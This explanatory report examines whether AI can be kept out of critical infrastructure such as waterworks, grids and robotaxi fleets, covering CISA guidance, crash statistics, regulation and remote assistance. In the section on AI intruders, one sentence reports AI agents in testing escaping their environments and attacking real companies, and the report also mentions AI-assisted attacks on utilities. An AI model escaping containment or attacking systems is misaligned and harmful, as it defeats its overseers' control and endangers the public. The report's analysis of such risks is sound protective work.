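# Keeping AI out of critical infrastructure, and what isolation would require

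## What "keeping AI out" can mean

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The US government lists sixteen critical sectors, including dams, health care and financial services, and private companies own and run many of them. Whether a society can keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of these systems depends a good deal on what "AI" and "out" mean. Machine learning has done some of the work in these systems for years, and an AI system can sit outside a power station's network while its advice still reaches the operators.

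Infrastructure runs on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts transportation systems and building controls as OT, along with industrial machinery, in its 2023 guide. Early OT was separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols. Operators later adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols so that they could see production figures in the office and make repairs remotely. According to NIST, this left OT with "significantly less isolation" from the outside world.

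### One plant, six levels

A waterworks can use a control loop to dose its water with chlorine. A sensor measures the chlorine, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target value and adjusts a dosing pump. Such loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes, often too fast or too regularly for a person to do the job.

A supervisory system above the controllers collects their readings, shows them to operators on a screen, raises alarms and sends new target values down. When the equipment is spread across a region, as pumping stations and power lines are, engineers call this system SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A SCADA control centre might poll its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds.

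Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. The right-hand column below lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. These come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies.

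| Purdue level | In the waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that sets the pump | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen and alarms for the chlorine line | Early warning of equipment faults |
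| 3: site-wide supervision | Servers and data archive for the whole works | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4: business network | Office computers at the works | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |
| 5: enterprise network | Email, customer and personnel systems at head office | As at level 4 |

The border between OT and IT runs between levels 3 and 4. Mathezer notes in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the SANS Institute, that the model was never meant for security and that the complete separation people assume at this border rarely exists today. Devices at lower levels control the process more directly and have fewer defences of their own, so Garver's *One Level at a Time*, an engineering firm's advice on such networks, recommends wiring a networked sensor straight to its PLC and keeping it off the main supervisory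 network.

The levels sort equipment by function, as *Industrial Cybersecurity Case Studies and Best Practices* stresses, regardless of location. A level 3 function can run in a supplier's data centre a thousand miles from the pump, so physical security at the site may not be enough to keep AI out.

### Three ways for AI to be present

CISA calls an OT system "AI-enabled" if it has at least one AI component. This definition is useful for taking inventory but less useful for removing AI, because the way to remove it depends on how it got into the system.

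*Embedded AI* is a trained model that is part of the controlled system, such as the software that drives a car. *AI with access* is an AI system outside the controls, but someone has given it permission to read from them or act on them. An *AI intruder* reaches infrastructure without permission, either because an attacker directs it or because it goes beyond its assigned task.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, an outage at PG&E, San Francisco's electricity supplier, cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, using software that treats such a signal as a four-way stop. At some of them, the software sent a request for confirmation before the car proceeded. These requests piled up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion.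 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and raised the possibility that an earthquake or a fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

The AI in those taxis is embedded. A firewall could not have kept it off the road that Saturday, because the model drives the car. Keeping AI out is a design choice that requires building or buying a vehicle that a person drives. Waymo instead began sending its whole fleet an update that gives the software more information about power outages.

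At the electricity supplier, the more likely form is AI with access. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. If PG&E adopted a similar tool, it would read measurements from the grid and propose actions to the staff. PG&E could remove the tool by withdrawing its permission, which means closing the account and stopping the data feed. The lines and breakers would work as they did before, though the staff might miss the help.

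PG&E would need a barrier to keep out an AI intruder, because an intruder has no permission to withdraw. The barrier could be a firewall, a device that passes data in only one direction, or a physical gap with no cable across it. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign in which attackers used commercial AI models and reached a water utility in the Monterrey region of Mexico. As far as investigators could tell, the attackers did not reach its operational systems. In 2026, AI agents being tested also left their test environments and attacked real companies.

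None of these measures can replace another. A perfect barrier around PG&E's control network would not remove the model from the taxi, and going back to human drivers would not protect the grid. The measures can also conflict, because any connection PG&E opens through the barrier for a tool it trusts is another route an intruder can try.

### Cases that strain the distinction

Grid operators forecast demand so that they can match generation to it. Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a set of slides from New England's grid operator, calls this forecasting the most successful application of AI and machine learning in grid operations. Even a forecasting model that has run for years counts as AI under the definition in US law that CISA adopts, because the definition covers systems whose predictions influence real environments. CISA also lists ladder logic, the rule-by-rule programming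 of ordinary PLCs, among AI techniques that involve no machine learning. A ban on everything CISA counts as AI would therefore shut down waterworks, which rely on PLCs.

Counting only trained models as AI is more workable, though still untidy. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand would count, while a conventional statistical formula may not, even if the two give such similar numbers that control-room staff would hardly notice which one they had. The forecasting model is AI with access as long as a person takes its output and decides which power stations to run. If the forecast feeds straight into the generators' schedule, the model is embedded because it has become part of the controls. Years of good service do not change how to classify the model, but they do make it harder to remove, since everyone has planned around it.

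A contractor who comes to the waterworks to repair a PLC may bring a laptop with a chatbot on it. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that well-meaning employees already try public tools such as ChatGPT on control-system problems. If the contractor only describes the fault and reads the answer, the chatbot has no connection to the PLC. If the contractor pastes in the controller's program, information leaves the site, but only advice comes back. The risk is more serious if the laptop runs an AI agent, which is software that can carry out actions on its own. If the agent can use the cable to the PLC, it has whatever access the contractor has.

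The waterworks gave permission to the contractor, whose laptop carries the AI agent. On a loose reading, that permission also covers the agent, which then counts as AI with access, while on a strict reading the agent is an intruder that somebody brought in. The strict reading seems better because nobody at the waterworks weighed the risk. On either reading, a firewall between levels 3 and 4 would not stop the agent, because the laptop connects below the firewall.

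Suppose the works sends its pump readings to a maintenance service in a supplier's cloud, and the supplier's update adds a model that decides which pump needs repair first. The works now relies on an AI system, though it has granted no new permission and opened no new connection. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants that follow the industry's zoning standards should have little risk from embedded AI, because the network blocks all traffic that the plant has not explicitly allowed. This stops a model that tries to open a new connection, but not one that uses a connection the plant already allows. It also doesn't remove a model that runs inside a device and never needs to communicate beyond its zone. The works therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to disclose such changes and lets the works refuse them.

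An AI tool may have read-only access and advise an operator who carries out every action. The tool has no network path to the pumps, but if the operator accepts every recommendation without checking, it effectively runs the plant. How often operators overrule the tool would be some evidence of whether they check, though a year without a single refusal might also mean that the tool was right all year. Read-only access can therefore amount to control, depending on operators' habits, which access lists don't record.

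### Attack surface, and why a car is different

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put data or commands into it. At the waterworks, these include the remote connection that technicians use for repairs, the radio link to a distant pumping station, the port where the contractor plugs in, and any PLC left reachable from the internet. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on one widely used make of PLC, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Sensors are also part of the attack surface, because a false reading can change how a pump runs, just as a false command can.

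Shrinking the attack surface and removing AI are separate jobs. At the waterworks, an engineer can do the first by unplugging the outside connections and the second by deleting the anomaly-detecting model from the PLC, which keeps dosing chlorine by its ordinary rules.

An engineer can disconnect a driverless car from outside networks but can't remove its AI, because a trained model turns the camera images into steering and braking. The car's attack surface includes the cellular modem, the software update channel, the satellite receiver, the service port, and the cameras and other sensors. Removing the modem and the update channel leaves no network through which an intruder could reach the car. It also removes the remote confirmations that Waymo's cars sometimes requested at dark traffic signals, so the car may drive less well or stop more often. The cameras remain exposed even then, because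 the car has to see and anyone can put something in front of a lens.

### The argument for exclusion

Some specialists think exclusion is the wrong aim. Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University argues in *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* (HSToday) that the efficiency gains are too large to give up and that some modern infrastructure is too complex to run without machine learning. He would keep the AI and add manual overrides, independent monitoring and fallback plans. The opposing argument, that a society can protect its infrastructure by keeping AI away from it, holds only if five premises are all true.

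1. **Harm needs a path.** An AI system can damage a physical process only if something carries its output there: a cable, a radio signal, a memory stick, or a person who acts on its advice. With embedded AI the path is already inside the machine.

2. **Operators can find the paths.** They have to know where AI is and what connects to what. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports "limited visibility" of where and how British infrastructure uses AI. The search also cannot stop at the company's own fence. NIST describes how the failure of a microwave link in a grid's control system could take a large generator offline and end in blackouts that reach water treatment and pipelines.

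3. **Operators can close them.** Some paths need only a pulled plug. Others, such as a taxi's cameras or a supplier's cloud connection, carry the service itself.

4. **The paths stay closed.** A contractor's visit or a software update can reopen one without anybody deciding to. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, whose company sells to this market, writes in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that security tends to deteriorate over time, because a system that is safe on Monday meets a newly discovered weakness on Tuesday.

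5. **The service still works.** Water has to flow and trains have to run after the AI and the connections are gone. NIST recommends designing OT so that it can step down from full automation to partial automation and then to manual operation. Bailey's overrides depend on this premise as much as exclusion does, since a manual override is useful only to people who can still run the system by hand.

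## Which functions could do without AI

Whether a service survives the loss of its AI depends on what the AI was doing. A waterworks can still pump water without its fault-predicting model, but a robotaxi company can't run its service without its driving model. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the function exists without AI, what people would lose by going back, and who would notice if a supplier put the AI back after the operator had removed it.

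Suppliers matter here because few operators write their own software. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), which wrote the December 2025 guidance together, note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A plant that replaces a broken part can therefore end up with both AI and a new internet connection.

### Five functions

Driverless cars need AI, because nobody has managed to write by hand the rules for recognising everything a car may meet in a street. But a city can have transport without driverless cars. San Francisco lost one robotaxi fleet in October 2023, when Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). People still had buses, taxis and their own cars.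 A city where hardly anyone still drove for a living would find it much harder to cope with the same loss.

No supplier could bring driverless taxis back unnoticed, since anyone can see an empty driver's seat. AI that assists a human driver is harder to see. Many new cars brake automatically for obstacles, often using a trained model to recognise them, so a city that banned robotaxis would still have AI applying the brakes in ordinary traffic.

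Cities timed traffic signals for decades without machine learning. The simplest controller follows a timetable, with one plan for the morning peak and another for the evening. Others lengthen a green light when a detector in the road registers approaching cars. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT, which British researchers began developing in the 1970s, recalculate timings across a network using formulas that engineers wrote. A city that removed a trained model could return to any of these methods, but queues would be longer, mostly where traffic has changed since the timetable was last revised. The safety loss should be small because, in a typical American signal cabinet, a separate device detects conflicting green lights and sets the junction flashing, regardless of which software set the timings. If the AI were reintroduced, drivers would not notice, but the city's traffic engineer would, provided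 that new timings still need an engineer's approval before they take effect.

Grid operators forecast demand long before they had neural networks, using formulas based on temperature, the hour and the day of the week. An operator that went back to these formulas would probably make larger errors, especially where clouds passing over rooftop solar panels shift demand. It would pay power stations to stand ready to cover those errors, which would raise customers' bills. Keeping AI out of the forecast entirely would be harder, because the formulas need temperatures from a weather forecast, and a neural network may have produced those. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a trained model into operation alongside its physics-based one in 2025.

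Without predictive maintenance, engineers service a machine on a fixed schedule, when a vibration reading passes a set limit, or when it breaks. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Because the case is invented, these targets are only a rough guide to what a real company would lose. The only risk the agencies list is that the company replaces equipment too early. A model that misses a failing generator seems worse, at least if the engineers have stopped making their own rounds. AI is most likely to return through the supplier's cloud, because the readings already go there.

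AI that advises control-room staff is perhaps the easiest kind to remove in its first year, because the staff still know how to do the job without it. After ten years it is one of the hardest to remove, because some staff have never balanced a grid without a list of suggestions on the screen, and the people who have are retiring. Its return is also the hardest to spot, since a routine update to the display software can add a box of recommended actions, and an operator who misses the old tool can ask a chatbot on a phone.

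The difficulty of removing AI therefore changes over time, so the result of a test run only at purchase will become outdated. Operators can slow this change by keeping the older method running alongside the new one. A utility that still runs its old demand formula every morning knows how much worse it is than the AI and can switch to it within hours.

### What the nine agencies advise

CISA published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with two American partners and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask operators to consider first whether an established tool already meets the need, but they do not recommend excluding AI. Most of the document is about how to add AI without losing the ability to run the plant.

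The agencies' table of uses by Purdue level lists language models only in the business networks, which comes close to excluding them from the plant floor. The agencies go further on safety, saying that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because such models can fabricate plausible answers. They are more permissive about small predictive models. Their examples at level 1, right beside the pumps and valves, include models that balance loads and help keep a process in a known safe state, which is closer to control than the word "predictive" suggests.

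CISA and ASD's ACSC set out the risks at length, and several of them bear directly on removal:

- **Drift.** A model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. A waterworks that switches from river water to a well would give its model readings unlike any it had learned from.
- **Lack of explanation.** If engineers can't tell why a model produced an output, they take longer to find a fault and auditors have less to check. The agencies regard it as an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.
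- **False alarms.** These can stop a plant for no reason, and they distract operators, who may then make mistakes of their own.
- **Dependency.** Staff who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.
- **Attack.** An intruder can manipulate the model or its data. The plant data that a company gathers in one place for training would also help someone plan a precise attack on the equipment.

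The agencies recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses, so that they don't become dependent on it. For example, an operator can touch a pump casing to feel whether it is running hot, without relying on a model.

The agencies want operators to rely heavily on supplier contracts. An operator should demand details of every AI feature, a list of the product's software components, and the location where the supplier hosts the model. The supplier should have to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also ask whether the product can run on their premises without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and should secure the right to switch AI features off themselves. These terms would let an operator know if AI came back into its systems, provided the supplier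 keeps to them. However, a small water utility buying one controller from a large manufacturer has little power to insist on them.

The agencies prefer that the plant push readings out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the OT network. Where data must cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. This arrangement suits forecasting and maintenance, which need readings from the plant and can return their results to a person, but not a model that adjusts a pump every second. The agencies also advise against leaving AI in active control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

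Their failsafe demands amount to requiring that a plant be able to remove its AI on any working day. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to its non-AI system. Their safety and emergency procedures should also describe how the AI can fail and how staff would bypass or replace it.

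The agencies call every action under the guidance voluntary and let each operator choose its own thresholds. They also acknowledge contributions from companies such as Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, which sell AI-based security products. These companies have an interest in guidance that helps operators adopt AI, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

### What removal would cost on the roads

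We can only guess what would be lost by removing AI from most of these functions, but there are measurements for robotaxis because Waymo publishes its mileage and US regulators require reports of its crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. It is the largest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites for its safety figures, and it comes from the company's own research programme. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians were also less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

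Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body funded by insurers, and their 2026 study is still a preprint. Crash reports for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare, because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers cut 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They ignored the cost of the car's expensive sensors and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

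The table sets their results beside Waymo's latest figures, which the company publishes itself and which run to June 2026.

| Source and driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68–89%) |
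| Waymo, 271.3 million | With injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two human injury rates differ by a factor of two and a half, and the gap is wider in San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives most weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes recorded by the police, across the whole urban area. Their rate for Waymo's cars in San Francisco was 0.31, which is lower than either human rate. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is more trustworthy than the exact percentage. Waymo's advantage in police-reportable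 crashes also varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but there was none in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

One of critics' objections is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with no one aboard. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes compared, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that crashes that set off airbags, which fire whether or not anyone is aboard, show a similar reduction. That reply seems sound, because empty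 cars make the injury figures look better but don't explain most of the difference in how often the cars crash.

Rear-end collisions are a second complaint. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, put the rate for self-driving cars at roughly twice that of human drivers and pointed to "phantom braking", in which a car stops hard for no obvious reason. The essay covers events up to 2023. In the later IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Jang found the same pattern across the industry. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another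 vehicle struck them.

The former adviser's point about software has held up better. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes can go unnoticed until a particular situation exposes them. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its model had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements. Unlike a driver's fatigue, a flaw like this can affect every car that runs the same software. Crash rates from good years are a poor guide to how often such a flaw will surface. Even so, the IEEE Spectrum article calls a ban irresponsible and recommends permits and defined operating limits.

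The evidence also covers only part of driving. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars run only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its main cities get little snow. Waymo also says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and the IIHS data support this. Human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on comparable roads, so a fleet that was only as safe would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

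None of this necessarily applies to other companies, whose crash rates are unknown because they publish little or no mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers the federal data not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers depend on. Jang's language model, using these descriptions, identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car did the hitting.

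Suppose, then, that human drivers had covered Waymo's 50 million miles at the average rate that Teoh and his co-authors measured. There would have been about 140 more police-reportable crashes and about 60 more with injuries. Waymo's own estimate for its 271.3 million miles is 841 more injury crashes, 55 of them serious or fatal. (The average driver includes the drunk and the distracted, but Waymo also cites an insurance study, still under review, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.)

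These sums assume that people would drive every mile that robotaxis now drive. They would drive fewer, because private cars don't travel empty to the next passenger and some riders would take a bus or stay at home. But at the IIHS injury rates, robotaxis could drive five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. Removing AI from the roads would therefore probably increase injuries, at least in the cities where Waymo already operates. Someone who favours removal has to argue that it would prevent greater harm, such as from a hidden flaw or an attack that affects the whole fleet at once.

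### Rules that exclude a supplier, and rules that exclude nothing

A government that wants AI out of infrastructure can ban particular suppliers, ban a function, or allow everything subject to conditions. The US Commerce Department banned particular suppliers in its connected-vehicle rule of January 2025. The rule covers the equipment and software that let passenger vehicles communicate by radio, and the software that drives them without constant human supervision. Companies may not import or sell cars with such software if a firm under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction supplied it. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and the communications hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule does not cover receivers that cannot transmit, such as those for satellite positioning.

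The rule therefore does not keep AI out of cars. It allows an American company's driving model but bans a Chinese company's, even if the Chinese model crashes less often. To comply, manufacturers and importers mainly have to file declarations of conformity with the department and keep the supporting records for ten years. To sign a declaration honestly, a carmaker has to find out who wrote the code in its parts, including parts that came from a supplier's supplier. An infrastructure operator would need the same kind of information to notice AI returning to its systems, and the rule shows that a government can make companies collect it. The rule exempts software from before 17 March 2026, provided that no covered Chinese or Russian firm maintains or alters it afterwards.

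The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows AI in critical infrastructure under certain conditions. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but none of the bans concerns running infrastructure. The Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can stop it. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside examiner, and then registers the system with national authorities. Those authorities can demand the provider's documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

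The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. By that description, the strictest duties apply to AI that a waterworks could remove and still deliver water. A model that runs the pumps is less clearly covered, though the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. A demand forecast that only saves money probably isn't covered. Driverless cars mostly come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

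The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure class and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until someone changes its design significantly. Utilities therefore have more than a year to install AI that may stay exempt for a long time.

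Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly protects the use of computers from government restriction, and it does not bar AI from any function. Under one section, anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework for AI risk. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The deployer may write the policy after the system is running, and that section does not assign any agency to inspect it. The original bill would have required a way to disable the AI and return the facility to human control, as well as yearly tests of a plan to operate without it. Legislators removed those requirements, so an operator can comply fully without knowing whether the plant can run with the AI switched off.

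## The links a driverless fleet depends on

A driverless taxi runs its driving model on board, so it can steer and brake without a signal. The taxi service depends on at least six links, many of them over mobile phone networks. A fleet could lose some of these for weeks without trouble, but losing others can leave cars stopped in traffic within minutes.

### Six links

The dispatch link carries bookings, destinations and orders to return to the depot. A car that loses this link during a trip already has its destination and should be able to finish. With no next job, it then has to park or drive to a depot whose location it has stored. The operator also can't order its cars off the streets without the link. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

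Map updates record new lane markings, closed roads and moved signals. The car stores a detailed map of its city and compares it with what its sensors detect, so it can probably go days or weeks without an update on most streets. If a street no longer matches the map, the car may slow down, take another route or send a question to remote staff.

A car that misses a software update drives as it did before, including any mistakes, so the loss of the update link matters over months. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet to correct the software, after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported further cases in January, so the recall had not ended the problem. Without the update link, staff would have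 to install each correction at a depot.

Roadside transmitters send vehicle-to-road messages, such as the timing of a light change or a warning of roadworks. A robotaxi that reads traffic lights with its cameras can drive without these messages indefinitely. They would have been little help in the blackout, because a transmitter at a junction is likely to lose power along with the lights.

Rider support connects a passenger with a person through the car's screen or an app. The car drives equally well without it, but a passenger in a stopped car may need it at once. Waymo (2026) described its practice in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. If a car can't proceed, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, though they may get out if they choose. Its staff also contact the car when the software detects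 an interrupted trip. The commission had asked whether it should set a maximum response time for this support. Waymo opposed both a maximum and a requirement to report its response times.

Remote assistance is the link that human staff use to answer a car's requests for help. The car may drive many miles on ordinary streets without needing it, but may need an answer within seconds when its software can't interpret a scene. What the car does if no answer comes depends on the company.

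### What the remote staff do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. The table combines their reply letters with the one-way message delays, in milliseconds (ms), that some later gave his office.

| Company | What staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay | What the car does if it loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
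| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
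| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advise; a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph exists but had been used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |

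The companies other than Tesla describe the job as giving advice. Interiano (2026) compared it to the help a dispatcher gives a human lorry driver in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars' software and do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available agent trained for that type, who answers it and then returns to a common pool. The agent may only need to check whether the cabin is clean, or may need to draw a path around an obstacle. The software can delay or refuse the suggested path, for example when a cyclist is about to enter it.

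In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected to the variation in delay and to Waymo's use of staff abroad. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about Tesla, which allows remote driving at low speed and did not report its delay. Tesla does, however, require the car to be stationary and the connection to be good before a person takes over. The objection is weaker when remote staff only advise the car. Waymo wrote that the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines makes little difference.

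Markey's office also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and said this raised doubts about how autonomous the cars are. Waymo, at least, has too few agents to be driving its whole fleet remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. The fleet could still depend on these agents if the cars they help would otherwise block a road.

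Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. It attributes the drop to its vehicles getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. We can't tell from these shares whether the total number of remote interactions also fell.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, but a case in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 makes this harder to accept. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reported that a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody crashed. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, including some with human drivers.

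Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent's location makes the lack of a licence an unlikely explanation, and Waymo's overseas staff were not involved in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the software had no basis for overruling the agent. It can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it sent the question about the bus because it needed help interpreting what the sensors detected. The companies' assurance is therefore more believable for collisions than for the ambiguous scenes that remote assistance exists to resolve.

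Markey's office also questioned whether a car can always pull over without advice. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries, and stopped in the traffic lane. NTSB reported that an agent in Novi called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Waymo says that its software is designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff. The case doesn't disprove that claim, because staying beside an injured person may well have been right, but it shows the company using the link for a manoeuvre that a disconnected car would have to make alone.

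### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Some of San Francisco's traffic signals lost power by noon on the day of the blackout, and for several hours Waymo's cars had little trouble with them. Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area for at least part of the period between noon and 11 PM. At about 3 PM, the company began calling some back because its own facilities had lost power.

At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers came more slowly. Waymo had designed its cars to wait for an answer, so some waited at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

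In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with a person retrieving the car. The commission had asked how long the stoppages went on before Waymo acted, but the company gave no durations for individual stops. Since each lasted at least two minutes, the stops total at least 53 hours.

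Waymo cautioned that not all of the 1,593 stops were at dark signals. Some resulted from congestion, other people's erratic driving or an ordinary wait to merge. The state's definition covers stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, but Waymo says only a manual review of each stop can show whether the help was necessary. It also noted that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. These are fair reasons not to read 1,593 as the number of blocked junctions, but they don't explain the backlog, which Waymo itself reported.

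The filing also fits poorly with the letter Waymo sent Markey 18 days later. The company wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that a car that loses contact can drive on and find somewhere to pull over. During the blackout, many cars were still connected but waiting in a queue for an answer. Because they had not lost contact, they apparently didn't pull over as they would have if the connection had failed.

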